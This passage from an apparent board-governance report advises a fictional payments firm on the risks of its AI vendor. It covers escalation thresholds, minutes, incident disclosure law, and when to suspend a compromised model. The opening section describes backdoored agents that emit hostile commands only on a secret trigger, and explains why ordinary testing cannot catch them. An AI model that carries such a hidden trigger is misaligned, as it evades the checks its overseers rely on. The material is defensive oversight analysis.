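The bottom row matters most for a state attack. If the model misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, and no test contains it, then p is zero and running more of those tests doesn't help. Testers can't realistically guess the trigger either, since there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents came close to this case. Without the trigger, they produced hostile commands at a rate of at most 0.06 per cent, so 300 tests would have had at best a 16 per cent chance of catching one.

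Researchers are finding better ways to look for triggers, but these require access to a model's weights or internal calculations, which the vendor has and Larkfield lacks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that can often read part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's internal calculations with those of a reference model trained on harmless text, so the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Larkfield can ask the vendor whether it runs such checks.

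### Testing whether the model has changed

A customer can more easily find out whether a hosted model has changed at all. Chauvin and colleagues first look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. With randomness set to its minimum, the model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one word more likely, and the model then gives that word every time. Their monitor sends five such prompts three times each and compares the answers with an earlier record.

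They tested the method on nine models with up to 9 billion parameters. Given a changed model and an unchanged one, it rated the changed one as more suspicious about 90 per cent of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices OpenAI charges for its GPT-4.1 model. The team also watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One provider had announced its change, which replaced the model with an entirely different one.

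This kind of test could catch tampering that ordinary test questions miss. If an intruder retrained Larkfield's pinned model to add a backdoor, the ties might break even though every visible answer stayed correct. It is reasonable to hope so, but Chauvin and colleagues tested only retraining, deleting weights and adding noise, not deliberate backdoors. The test can't reveal a backdoor that was there when Larkfield made its first record. It also can't identify the cause of a change, and if eight services in 53 change within a month, most alarms will be routine. The services in the study were mostly inexpensive, so the method may work less well on the leading models.

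Some vendors let customers see the probability the model gave each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a single short answer is then enough to detect even one step of extra training. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects when a provider secretly sends some requests to a different model. When 10 per cent of requests were diverted, it detected the substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents. The tester has to score the answers on its own machines, which probably limits the method to models with public weights.

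### What directors may conclude from a clean report

If 300 varied tests produce no failures, Larkfield's directors can conclude that the model probably misbehaves on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary enquiries. These results do not rule out tampering with the model or spying at the vendor.

Many board reports mark each risk green, amber or red. A green mark for "vendor espionage" would be misleading, because management would have the same evidence whether or not a spy was reading Larkfield's requests. "Cannot observe" would be more accurate, and would help the board focus on what Larkfield sends the vendor, which Larkfield can control.

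### Which committee owns the matter

One committee should be responsible for the AI vendor. In *Operational AI Washing* (2026), Coleman, King and Janvier, lawyers at the firm Akerman, advise boards to write this responsibility into the committee's charter so that it survives a change of members. They prefer a risk or technology committee where customers interact with the AI, and an audit committee where the AI mainly affects financial reporting, but they think choosing clearly matters more than which committee is chosen. Only 17 per cent of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation*.

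Larkfield would probably choose its audit committee to oversee the vendor. The committee's charter should also require the chair to report to the full board every quarter, because SolarWinds' two committees went 26 months without telling the board anything about cybersecurity. The Irish directors need their own copy of each report. Larkfield needs its own committee even if the vendor has set up the one that the White House Accord calls for, because the vendor's committee answers to the vendor's shareholders.

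The head of security, the head of internal audit and the company's top lawyer should each be able to call the committee's chair without the chief executive's permission. At Teligent, managers decided what the board heard about the FDA's letters, and a right to bypass them would have given a worried employee a way to reach the board. Coleman and colleagues also recommend that whoever runs AI governance have direct access to the committee.

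A right like this is hard to use because few people want to go over their boss's head. Larkfield can make it less awkward by having the committee speak with the head of security alone at every meeting, so that a private conversation isn't a sign of trouble. The committee should also have to agree before anyone dismisses that person or cuts their pay. In most cases the caller should tell the chief executive at the same time, because a chief executive who learns of an intrusion from a director will lose hours in responding to it.

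### The quarterly report

The UK's voluntary code calls for formal cyber reports at least quarterly, and MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guide for directors, suggests reporting on AI about as often. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, expects boards to oversee reporting on their firms' dependence on suppliers, with clear triggers for action, according to Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, though APRA said it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage.

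Larkfield's report could fit on two pages and contain:

- each high-ranking use of the vendor's models, and any permission an agent has gained since the last report;
- the most customer records a compromised agent could reach in a day;
- every security notice from the vendor, with the delay between the vendor's discovery and Larkfield's learning of it;
- unexplained key use and blocked actions, beside the figures for the previous four quarters;
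- the number and type of tests, the failures, and any change in a pinned model that the vendor has not explained;
- evidence the vendor refused to give, and promises it has missed;
- what management cannot observe.

A low number can be misleading, since zero blocked connections might mean that there was nothing to block that quarter or that the logging program had stopped working. Staff should therefore send a harmless test alert every month and report how long it took to reach the right person. MoFo says more generally that boards should check that controls exist in practice as well as on paper.

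### When directors should get a call

An escalation threshold is a condition set in advance that obliges staff to pass a matter to executives or directors within a stated time, without waiting for the quarterly report. Coleman and colleagues advise boards to write down their thresholds and set them lower for AI than for other operational risks, because AI governance is new and problems can develop quickly. The thresholds below are samples for Larkfield.

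| Event | Who must hear | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor reports an intruder in systems that hold Larkfield's requests or keys | Chief executive and committee chair; then all directors | 2 hours; 24 hours |
| Someone outside Larkfield uses one of its keys | Head of security; also the chair if customer records may have leaked | 30 minutes; 4 hours |
| The support agent reaches 5,000 lookups in a day | Head of security; also the chair if there is no ordinary explanation | 1 hour; 4 hours |
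| The coding agent tries to run a program from an unfamiliar address | Head of security; also the chair if staff cannot explain it | 1 hour; 24 hours |
| A government agency warns of an active attack on the vendor or on software that Larkfield uses to reach it | Chief executive and chair | 12 hours |
| A pinned model changes, and the vendor has not explained why within two working days | Chair | The same day |
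| A newspaper reports a general weakness at the vendor | Committee | Next quarterly report |

Where an event involves Irish customers' records, the chair of the Irish board should get the call at the same time.

The deadline for calling the chair should run from when an employee has good reason to suspect one of these events. If it ran from confirmation, a cautious investigator could delay the call for a week, and some legal deadlines for telling outsiders might pass. Staff should also act before they call. An engineer who sees a stolen key in use should cancel it immediately, since the call is to inform the chair, not to ask permission.

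The thresholds for calling the chair need adjusting. A chair who gets calls every week will start to ignore them. If a year passes without a call while the logs show several unexplained events, the thresholds are too high or people aren't following them. The committee can check whether the thresholds are working by comparing the year's calls with the security team's list of incidents.

### Minutes

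Minutes are the official record of a board or committee meeting. In Delaware they are among the first documents that shareholders get when they inspect a company's records before suing. Coleman and colleagues give an example of a worthless minute, in which a technology chief gives an update and "no action was taken". For Larkfield, the difference might look like this:

| Useless minute | Useful minute |
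|---|---|
| The head of security updated the committee on AI vendors. The committee noted the report. | The head of security reported that the support agent could still look up customers with no open enquiry. A director asked why the repair was three weeks late. The committee asked for completion by 14 May, a written explanation if that date slipped, and a report at the June meeting. |

A judge can't tell from the first board minute whether anyone understood the problem. The second records what the directors knew, asked and ordered. Records of attempts to fix problems helped Boeing's directors in 2026, even though one problem persisted.

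Coleman and colleagues overstate the value of a useful minute in thinking that it satisfies both parts of the duty of oversight. It proves only what happened at one meeting, and they acknowledge that Delaware has no final decision applying the duty to AI. The minute also creates a risk, because if nobody mentions the repair in June, a shareholder can show that the directors knew about the weakness and failed to follow up. Directors can best protect themselves by carrying out the follow-up it records. MoFo draws a similar lesson from a Delaware decision about TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, and warns that directors who set up reports but never follow them up may still face liability if the failure reflects bad faith.

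### How a warning gets lost

Bad news tends to get milder as staff pass it up to the board. Suppose the vendor writes that it "cannot rule out" that an intruder read customers' requests. Larkfield's security team summarises this as "no evidence of access to our data", and the slide for the directors shows a green circle. The directors now believe the data is safe, which the vendor never claimed, even though nobody lied. Attaching the vendor's original notice to the board report would prevent this, and internal auditors could compare a few summaries with their sources each year.

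APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries without examining risks such as unpredictable model behaviour, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI related risk management and governance* (2026). Vendors' sales teams also have little reason to say much about how a foreign intelligence service might break in.

Quarterly meetings are also too slow for responding to an attack. On average, an attack would come about 45 days before the next meeting, while some Artex intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* reports that APRA's letter warned that AI "can shorten the attack cycle". Even if the chair is called within two hours, the data might already be gone. Directors therefore contribute most before an attack, by setting the limits and making sure that someone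 on duty has the authority to cancel a key at any hour. The intruder at Hugging Face spread during a weekend, so at least one of Larkfield's practice calls should take place on a Saturday.

Directors may also not know enough to question what they hear. Capital Brief's *APRA warns banks, super funds and insurers have fallen behind on AI* reports that APRA observed many boards still developing the technical literacy they needed to challenge management on AI. Some good questions need little technical knowledge. For example, a director could ask how the report would differ if a spy had been reading Larkfield's requests since January. If it wouldn't differ, the board can't rely on the report to reveal that kind of spying. For harder questions, the committee can hire an adviser who reports to it and not to management.

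Government secrecy leaves the gap that is hardest to close. A government may know that another state has broken into a vendor's network but be unable to say so without revealing how it found out. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves need access to classified threat assessments. A payments company is even less likely to get them. Public warnings can be too vague to act on. According to Daily Sabah, the US National Security Agency said on 2 December 2026 that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, and added in a joint statement with other officials that the risk was not immediate and widespread.

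A company might employ someone with a security clearance who hears more. That person usually can't repeat it to directors who lack one, and might only be able to say, "I recommend that we cut the agent's access this week, and I can't tell you why." Larkfield's board should decide in advance how it would treat such advice. Reducing an agent's access for a week does little harm, so the directors could reasonably agree to that on trust and require more evidence for anything drastic.

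### What boards do now

The best independent figures on board responsibility for cybersecurity come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK government's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. It randomly sampled 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. Only 31 per cent had a board member responsible for cybersecurity, but most British businesses are tiny and some have no formal board. Among the 155 sampled businesses with at least 250 employees, the figure was 68 per cent.

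The main US figures come from NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025). NACD is a directors' association, so the answers are self-reported by boards, and respondents may be more diligent than average.

| Practice | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers or directors get cyber updates at least quarterly | 81% | Large UK businesses, DSIT and the Home Office |
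| The company reviews its direct suppliers' cyber risks | 48% | Large UK businesses, DSIT and the Home Office |
| The board assessed risks from suppliers in the past year | 61% | 162 respondents at US public companies, NACD |
| The board took part in a test of the response plan in the past year | 33% | The same 162 |
| A committee's charter covers AI | 27% | 146 respondents at US public companies, NACD |
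| The board has had an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% | The same 146 |
| The board has set metrics for management's reports on AI | 6% | The same 146 |

Many more boards discuss AI than organise their oversight of it. In the NACD survey, 62 per cent had set aside time for full-board discussion of AI, about ten times the share that had set metrics. The largest companies seem to be further ahead. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned oversight of AI to a particular committee, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026).

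Directors also rate themselves generously. Of 160 respondents to an NACD survey, 75 per cent agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and 85 per cent were confident that the company could respond effectively to a serious incident. Only a third of boards had taken part in a test that could help show whether that confidence was justified. Executives are less positive about boards. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41 per cent of 523 executives rated their board's overall performance as good or excellent, up from 29 per cent in 2021.

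None of these surveys covered whether a board would hear within hours that an AI vendor had been breached. The closest evidence isn't encouraging. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 24 per cent of UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI had any cybersecurity practices for managing its risks. Across all UK businesses, only 6 per cent reviewed risks in their wider supply chain, which includes model vendors they use through someone else's software.

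## Disclosure when the vendor is the one attacked

Investors, regulators and Larkfield's own customers may have a right to be told about an attack on the vendor, even though Larkfield does not own the machines attacked. If news of the breach is delayed inside Larkfield, the company may miss a legal deadline for telling them. The vendor has reporting duties too, but few require it to tell customers such as Larkfield.

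### Telling investors about an incident

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added in 2023, covers cyber incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material and describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Proposed Rules On Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures* quotes the test of materiality, which is older than the rule, as a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important".

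The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so it could be tempted to put off deciding. The rule therefore requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that a board committee responsible for the decision would cause unreasonable delay if it deliberately met later than it normally could.

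The rule covers information systems "owned or used" by the company, so an attack on a vendor can trigger it. Larkfield uses the vendor's machines to process payment histories, so a theft from those machines could be Larkfield's incident as well as the vendor's. In 2023 the SEC declined to exempt suppliers' systems. It said that the supplier, the customer, both or neither might have to file, depending on the circumstances. It also said that a customer generally doesn't have to inquire beyond its regular channels of communication with the supplier. If only the vendor's weights were stolen, Larkfield would rarely have to file.

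A company can file before it has all the required facts. It says which ones are missing and amends the filing within four business days of establishing them. It can also leave out technical details that would hamper its response to the incident.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can add another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, a final 60.

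AT&T's 2024 filing involved both a supplier's system and a delay of this kind. On 19 April the company learned of a claim that someone had copied its customers' call records, held in its account with a cloud supplier. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and again in June, and AT&T filed on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim.

### The annual description of board oversight

Regulation S-K lists what companies must tell investors outside their financial statements. Item 106 requires a company to describe each year how it manages material cyber risks, including whether it has processes for overseeing risks from outside service providers. The company must also describe the board's oversight, name any responsible committee and explain how that committee learns about the risks.

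Item 106 requires a company to describe its oversight but lets the company decide how to arrange it. Weak oversight of its AI vendor would not put Larkfield in breach, but describing strong oversight that did not exist could mislead investors. Suppose the annual report said that Larkfield "rigorously assesses" its AI suppliers when management had only collected a SOC 2 report. After an attack, a shareholder's lawyer would compare that sentence with the committee's minutes.

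### European deadlines

European law has much shorter deadlines, though the first reports go to authorities and not to the public.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | A significant incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware; fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that notice | The national response team or authority; users of the service where appropriate |
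| DORA, Article 19 | A major technology incident at a financial firm | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware; second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month later | The financial regulator; clients, if the incident affects their financial interests |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | The data protection authority; the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

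Under DORA's technical standards, an incident that affects critical services is major if it either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or passes two thresholds from a longer list, such as affecting more than 100,000 clients or costing more than €100,000. It is less clear whether an intrusion confined to the vendor's machines counts as an intrusion into the financial firm's systems. A cautious firm would report it and explain the doubt.

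The GDPR deadline depends on who controls the data. The vendor is normally a processor, handling personal data on the customer's instructions, and must tell the customer about a breach "without undue delay". European data protection authorities consider the customer aware of the breach once the processor has told it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so Larkfield's lawyers should check the current text.

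NIS2 probably doesn't cover Larkfield's Irish subsidiary, but it usually covers cloud hosts. A host that suffers a significant incident may therefore have to tell its customers, even if the model's developer says nothing.

### The unfinished American rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require incident reports to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but the requirement is not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House budget office for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

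Under the 2024 proposal, a company would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply. Financial services is one of those sectors, so Larkfield's parent could have to comply unless it counts as a small business. The proposal also covers some compromises of third parties, which could include AI vendors.

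Officials say they want to limit duplicate reporting. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A report to another federal agency could satisfy the rule if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. But a listed company would still have to file with the SEC, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes.

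### What the vendor has to report

A spy's theft of a model could fall outside two of the three main sets of rules that require frontier vendors to report incidents to governments.

| Rule | When stolen or altered weights count | Recipient and deadline | Duty to tell customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, modification or removal that "results in death or bodily injury" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | None |
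| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California's definition after amendments in 2026 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | None |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes removal of the weights | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within 5 days of the vendor learning that its model was involved | None |

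Under SB 53, a vendor would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model unless someone was hurt. The law's other triggers, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, also depend mostly on damage that has already happened. If the vendor discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a customer could not get one from the state.

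New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. The state then moved the text much closer to California's.

The European code fits espionage best because it calls for a report even if no injury has occurred. The code is voluntary, but a vendor that has not signed it must still report serious incidents under the AI Act. The Act defines these by their consequences, such as death, serious property damage or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

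Customers' rights to hear from the vendor come mainly from older laws on personal data and from the contract. In addition to the GDPR's rule for processors, California law requires a business that holds personal information for someone else to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. For anything else, such as an altered model, Larkfield depends on the contractual notice described earlier. A vendor listed in the United States also comes under Item 1.05, so its customers would learn of a material incident from a public filing, at the same time as everyone else.

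### The intrusion at OpenAI in 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not announce it publicly, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and did not report it to the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it about 15 months after staff did.

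Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI later dismissed him for political reasons. The company denied that his concerns led to his departure and disputed his account of its security.

OpenAI had some reason to stay silent, because a customer who received a notice would have had no password to change and no records to protect. But the company was relying on its own judgment that the hacker worked alone, and by not calling the FBI it gave up the help of the people best placed to test that judgment. Its silence also kept evidence about its defences from customers when many were deciding how much to rely on it.

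The same silence would probably be lawful in the United States today. The hacker stole no model weights and injured nobody, so SB 53 would not apply, and Item 1.05 does not bind a company without public reporting duties. Under the EU code, the vendor would have to decide whether the theft of design details was a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Nine days of silence: a timeline for Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's vendor finds an intruder on a Monday, day 0, in systems that hold its customers' prompts. On Wednesday, day 9, it writes to tell those customers that their prompts "may have been read". Larkfield receives the notice at 10:00 Irish time. Larkfield's Irish subsidiary controls its own customers' data and has classed payment enquiries as a critical function.

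| Day | Event | Clocks | Decision for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Monday | The vendor finds the intruder | The vendor's duty to tell customers about breaches of personal data, once it knows of one; any 24-hour notice in the contract | None, because Larkfield knows nothing |
| 9, Wednesday, 10:00 | The notice arrives | DORA's 24 hours; GDPR's 72 hours; the SEC's duty to judge materiality without unreasonable delay | Staff replace keys and cut what the agents send; the committee chair hears by noon; directors and executives stop trading Larkfield's shares |
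| 9, Wednesday, 15:00 | Irish managers classify the incident as major | DORA's 4 hours | Send the first notice to the Central Bank of Ireland by 19:00 |
| 12, Saturday, 10:00 | GDPR deadline | The 72 hours include the weekend | Report to Ireland's Data Protection Commission; decide whether to tell the people affected |
| 14, Monday | DORA's second report is due by noon, under an extension that most smaller firms get at weekends | The SEC's four business days, if Larkfield decides that the incident is material | The audit committee reviews management's judgement of materiality |
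| 18, Friday | Form 8-K is due | None new | File what Larkfield knows and say what is missing |

American state laws on personal data set later deadlines. Mondaq's article on the SEC's proposed rules gives their usual limits as 30 to 60 days, or "without unreasonable delay". These laws generally apply to a name combined with something sensitive, such as a card number. If Larkfield had already removed card numbers from the support agent's requests, it might not have to notify anyone under many of them.

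Larkfield can still meet all of these deadlines despite the vendor's silence, because they run from day 9. But over those nine days its support agent sends 4,000 enquiries a day, 36,000 in all, to machines that an intruder may still be reading. If the contract promised notice within 24 hours, the vendor is eight days late. Without such a promise, Larkfield would have to argue that nine days was an "undue delay" under data protection law. That argument is strong if the vendor knew on day 0 that the intruder could reach personal data, and weaker if it needed a week to find out.

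The board has few decisions to make on day 9, when speed matters most. Managers classify the incident and send the European reports. The Irish directors should hear of the classification the same day, without waiting for the American parent to finish its own analysis. Management also makes the first judgment on materiality, usually through a small group that includes the finance chief and the company's top lawyer. The directors should make sure that group meets quickly and test its reasoning.

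### Judging materiality on partial facts

Larkfield doesn't know on day 14 whether anyone read its prompts, but it can work out the most that an intruder could have seen. Suppose the vendor says the intruder had access for no more than 30 days. Larkfield's gateway recorded 120,000 enquiries in that period, so at most 120,000 of its two million customers are affected, or 6 per cent. With ten transactions in each request, the intruder could have seen up to 1.2 million transactions.

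The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely magnitude for the company. Suppose Larkfield makes a profit of $80 million a year. Its finance staff estimate a 25 per cent chance that the intruder read the prompts, which would cost $6 million in legal work, customer support and lost business. The expected cost is $1.5 million, under 2 per cent of annual profit. On those figures alone, the incident looks immaterial.

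An average can hide the loss that investors care about most. For example, a merchant that brings in a fifth of Larkfield's revenue may have said it will leave if a foreign government obtained its shoppers' records. Investors would probably want to know that, even at a 10 per cent probability. The estimates are also rough, so if doubling the 25 per cent would change the answer, the directors should ask where that figure came from. They should also ask about the coding agent, because its prompts contain source code, and it is hard to price a weakness that a spy may have noticed in software that moves money.

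An incident can be serious for customers but immaterial to shareholders. A foreign intelligence service might want the payment records of only 50 people, such as journalists or officials, and the incident might have almost no effect on Larkfield's profits. The danger to those people could still be grave, and Irish data protection law would require the subsidiary to consider it. Larkfield could therefore be right to report to the Data Protection Commission on Saturday without filing a Form 8-K the following week.

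If management decides the incident is immaterial, it should record why and list the facts that would change its mind, such as proof that the intruder copied the code. Larkfield can still voluntarily tell investors about the incident under Item 8.01, the form's general heading for other events. In May 2024, the SEC official then in charge of company filings warned that using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents could confuse investors.

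### The SolarWinds case and the fines on customers

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that they had exaggerated the company's defences before the Russian attack and played down the attack afterwards. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He found that the company's first Form 8-K about the attack, filed within days and on incomplete facts, had conveyed how serious the situation was. But he let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false.

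On 20 November 2025 the SEC and the defendants agreed to end the rest of the case, on terms that bar the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court ruled on whether the website statement was fraudulent.

Larkfield's position is closer to that of SolarWinds' customers. In October 2024 the SEC fined four of them, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, a total of about $7 million for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the corrupted Orion software. The companies neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Avaya said that the hackers had read a limited number of emails but did not mention that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.

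Those fines rested on older rules against misleading statements, which would survive a repeal of Item 1.05. If Larkfield's next annual report warned that an AI vendor "could" suffer an attack, without mentioning the day 9 notice, it would risk repeating Unisys's mistake. The present SEC may be less inclined to punish such an omission. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected to the 2024 fines, and Paul Atkins, who has since become chairman, wants lighter disclosure rules.

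### The dispute over repeal

Five American trade associations for banks and securities firms petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05. In April 2026 they asked it to repeal Item 106 as well, in a letter published as SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). SIFMA represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers.

The associations mainly object that Item 1.05 forces companies to disclose an attack while it is still under way. A filing can alert the intruder, attract other attackers and take up the time of people who should be containing the damage. Early statements may also be wrong, and shareholders' lawyers or insurers can use them against the company. The associations add that criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. Financial institutions already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements, which the associations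 think help defence more than public disclosure does.

The associations also point out that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025, while companies made about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 after the SEC's clarification of May 2024. They infer that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. But companies seem to have followed the SEC's instruction to keep immaterial incidents out of Item 1.05, which would explain the figures at least as well.

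SIFMA argues against Item 106 both that companies' descriptions have become too similar to inform investors and that they give attackers a roadmap. These claims are in tension, because a foreign intelligence service seems unlikely to learn much from such generic text. The associations' best example is a specific detail, the names of the officers responsible for security, which could help someone impersonate or deceive those officers.

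Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation filed a joint response to the petition on 17 July 2025, according to the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. When the SEC adopted the rules, it argued that companies had been reporting attacks late, inconsistently or not at all, and that investors could not compare them. Several investor groups had supported the 2022 proposal. A confidential report to a bank regulator does not inform a shareholder who is deciding whether to sell. *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules* (2025), by the risk intelligence company RANE, adds that some companies might spend less on security if enforcement weakened.

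The associations' fallback proposal would matter more for attacks on AI vendors than their main demand, which is repeal. If the SEC keeps Item 106, the associations want its definitions to cover only systems within the company's control, and only incidents that cause actual harm and material disruption. If a spy read Larkfield's prompts on the vendor's machines, the incident would meet neither condition, because Larkfield does not control those machines and the service would have kept running. Larkfield would still have to avoid misleading investors, but the specific cyber rules would no longer cover the incident.

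By late November 2026 the SEC had not proposed changing either item. Its agenda had scheduled a broader proposal, "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", for October (LexBlog, *Updated SEC Rulemaking Agenda Published*, 2026), and National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cybersecurity as a possible topic for it. In November the SEC (2026) proposed new rules on disclosing executives' pay, but A&O Shearman's survey of the agency's reforms, *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (23 November 2026), describes no cyber proposal. A&O Shearman also doubts that the wider programme will outlast the current administration, so Larkfield would be unwise to dismantle its procedures in anticipation of a rule change.

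### When investigators want silence

The objection about alerting intruders carries more weight when the attacker is a state. Suppose the FBI finds a foreign intelligence service inside the vendor's network and wants to watch it for a month to learn which other systems it has entered. If the vendor warns thousands of customers, the spies will almost certainly find out. They could then erase their traces and return by a route nobody is watching. But the longer the vendor waits to warn customers, the more of their requests the spies can collect.

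The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure resolves only part of this conflict because it applies only to the Form 8-K. The Irish subsidiary would still have to report to the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission, though these reports are confidential. EU data protection law lets a company consider investigators' needs when deciding when to tell the people affected, and most American state laws allow a delay for law enforcement.

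SIFMA considers the federal procedure too narrow and too complicated. A company has to contact the FBI or another agency promptly after finding an incident material, and provide details when it knows least about the incident. Officials then have to reach a decision before the four business days run out, and a government shutdown could delay them.

A customer like Larkfield would get even less from the procedure. It may not know that the attacker is a state, and it could tell the FBI little that the vendor would not have told it already. By the time Larkfield has something to disclose, the vendor has usually told its other customers, so a delay would keep little secret. The delay is more useful to a listed vendor, which could postpone its own filing while investigators work.

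While it stays silent about the attack, the vendor might be able to protect customers by moving their requests to clean machines, although a careful intruder could notice the missing traffic. It could also ask customers to replace their keys without saying why. Larkfield should act on such a request the same day, even if it looks routine.

If the vendor does neither and says nothing for a month, the intruder could obtain records of up to 36 million payments when the support agent sends full histories, compared with 1.2 million when it sends only the last ten payments.

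## Suspending, replacing and leaving a vendor

Sending the model less data limits what a spy can collect, but a company that hears of a break-in at its vendor must also decide whether to keep using the model. If it waits until the day of the notice to discuss this, the argument could last for days, because the managers who rely on the agents will ask for proof and nobody will have any. The board can settle most of this beforehand by deciding how much suspicion justifies suspending the model, who may order the suspension, and what will do the model's work afterwards.

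### A break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the model is compromised, L the loss if a compromised model stays in use for a week, and C the extra cost of a week on the fallback. Suspending costs C whether or not the suspicion is correct. Carrying on costs p × L on average. Suspending is therefore cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

Suppose a week without both agents would cost Larkfield $0.5 million in temporary staff, overtime and delayed software, and a week of compromised use would cost $40 million. The threshold is 0.5 / 40, or 1.25 per cent. L, here $40 million, should include only the harm that stopping would prevent, so it excludes the loss of records that an intruder copied last month.

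Nobody at Larkfield can say whether the chance of a compromise is 5 per cent or 30 per cent, but under this rule they only have to judge whether it is more than 1.25 per cent, or one in 80. It almost certainly is if the vendor reports an intruder on the machines that run the model. The answer would probably be the same even if the loss estimate were badly wrong. If compromised use cost only $10 million a week, the threshold would still be just 5 per cent.

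A low threshold means many false alarms. If Larkfield suspended the agents 80 times, each time when the chance of disaster was exactly 1.25 per cent, it would expect 79 of the suspensions to be needless. The 80 suspensions would cost $40 million, as much as the one disaster they prevented. Directors should accept this before the first alarm, because an engineer who is blamed for a needless suspension will hesitate to order another.

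Even without a warning, the risk can exceed the rule's threshold for stopping. If intruders broke into the vendor once every 15 years and stayed unnoticed for ten weeks, the model would be compromised about 1.3 per cent of the time, just above the threshold. Larkfield would do better to reduce L than to stop. If limits on what the agents can reach cut this weekly loss to $5 million, the threshold rises to 10 per cent, and the company can keep working when warnings are vaguer.

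### Where the rule fails

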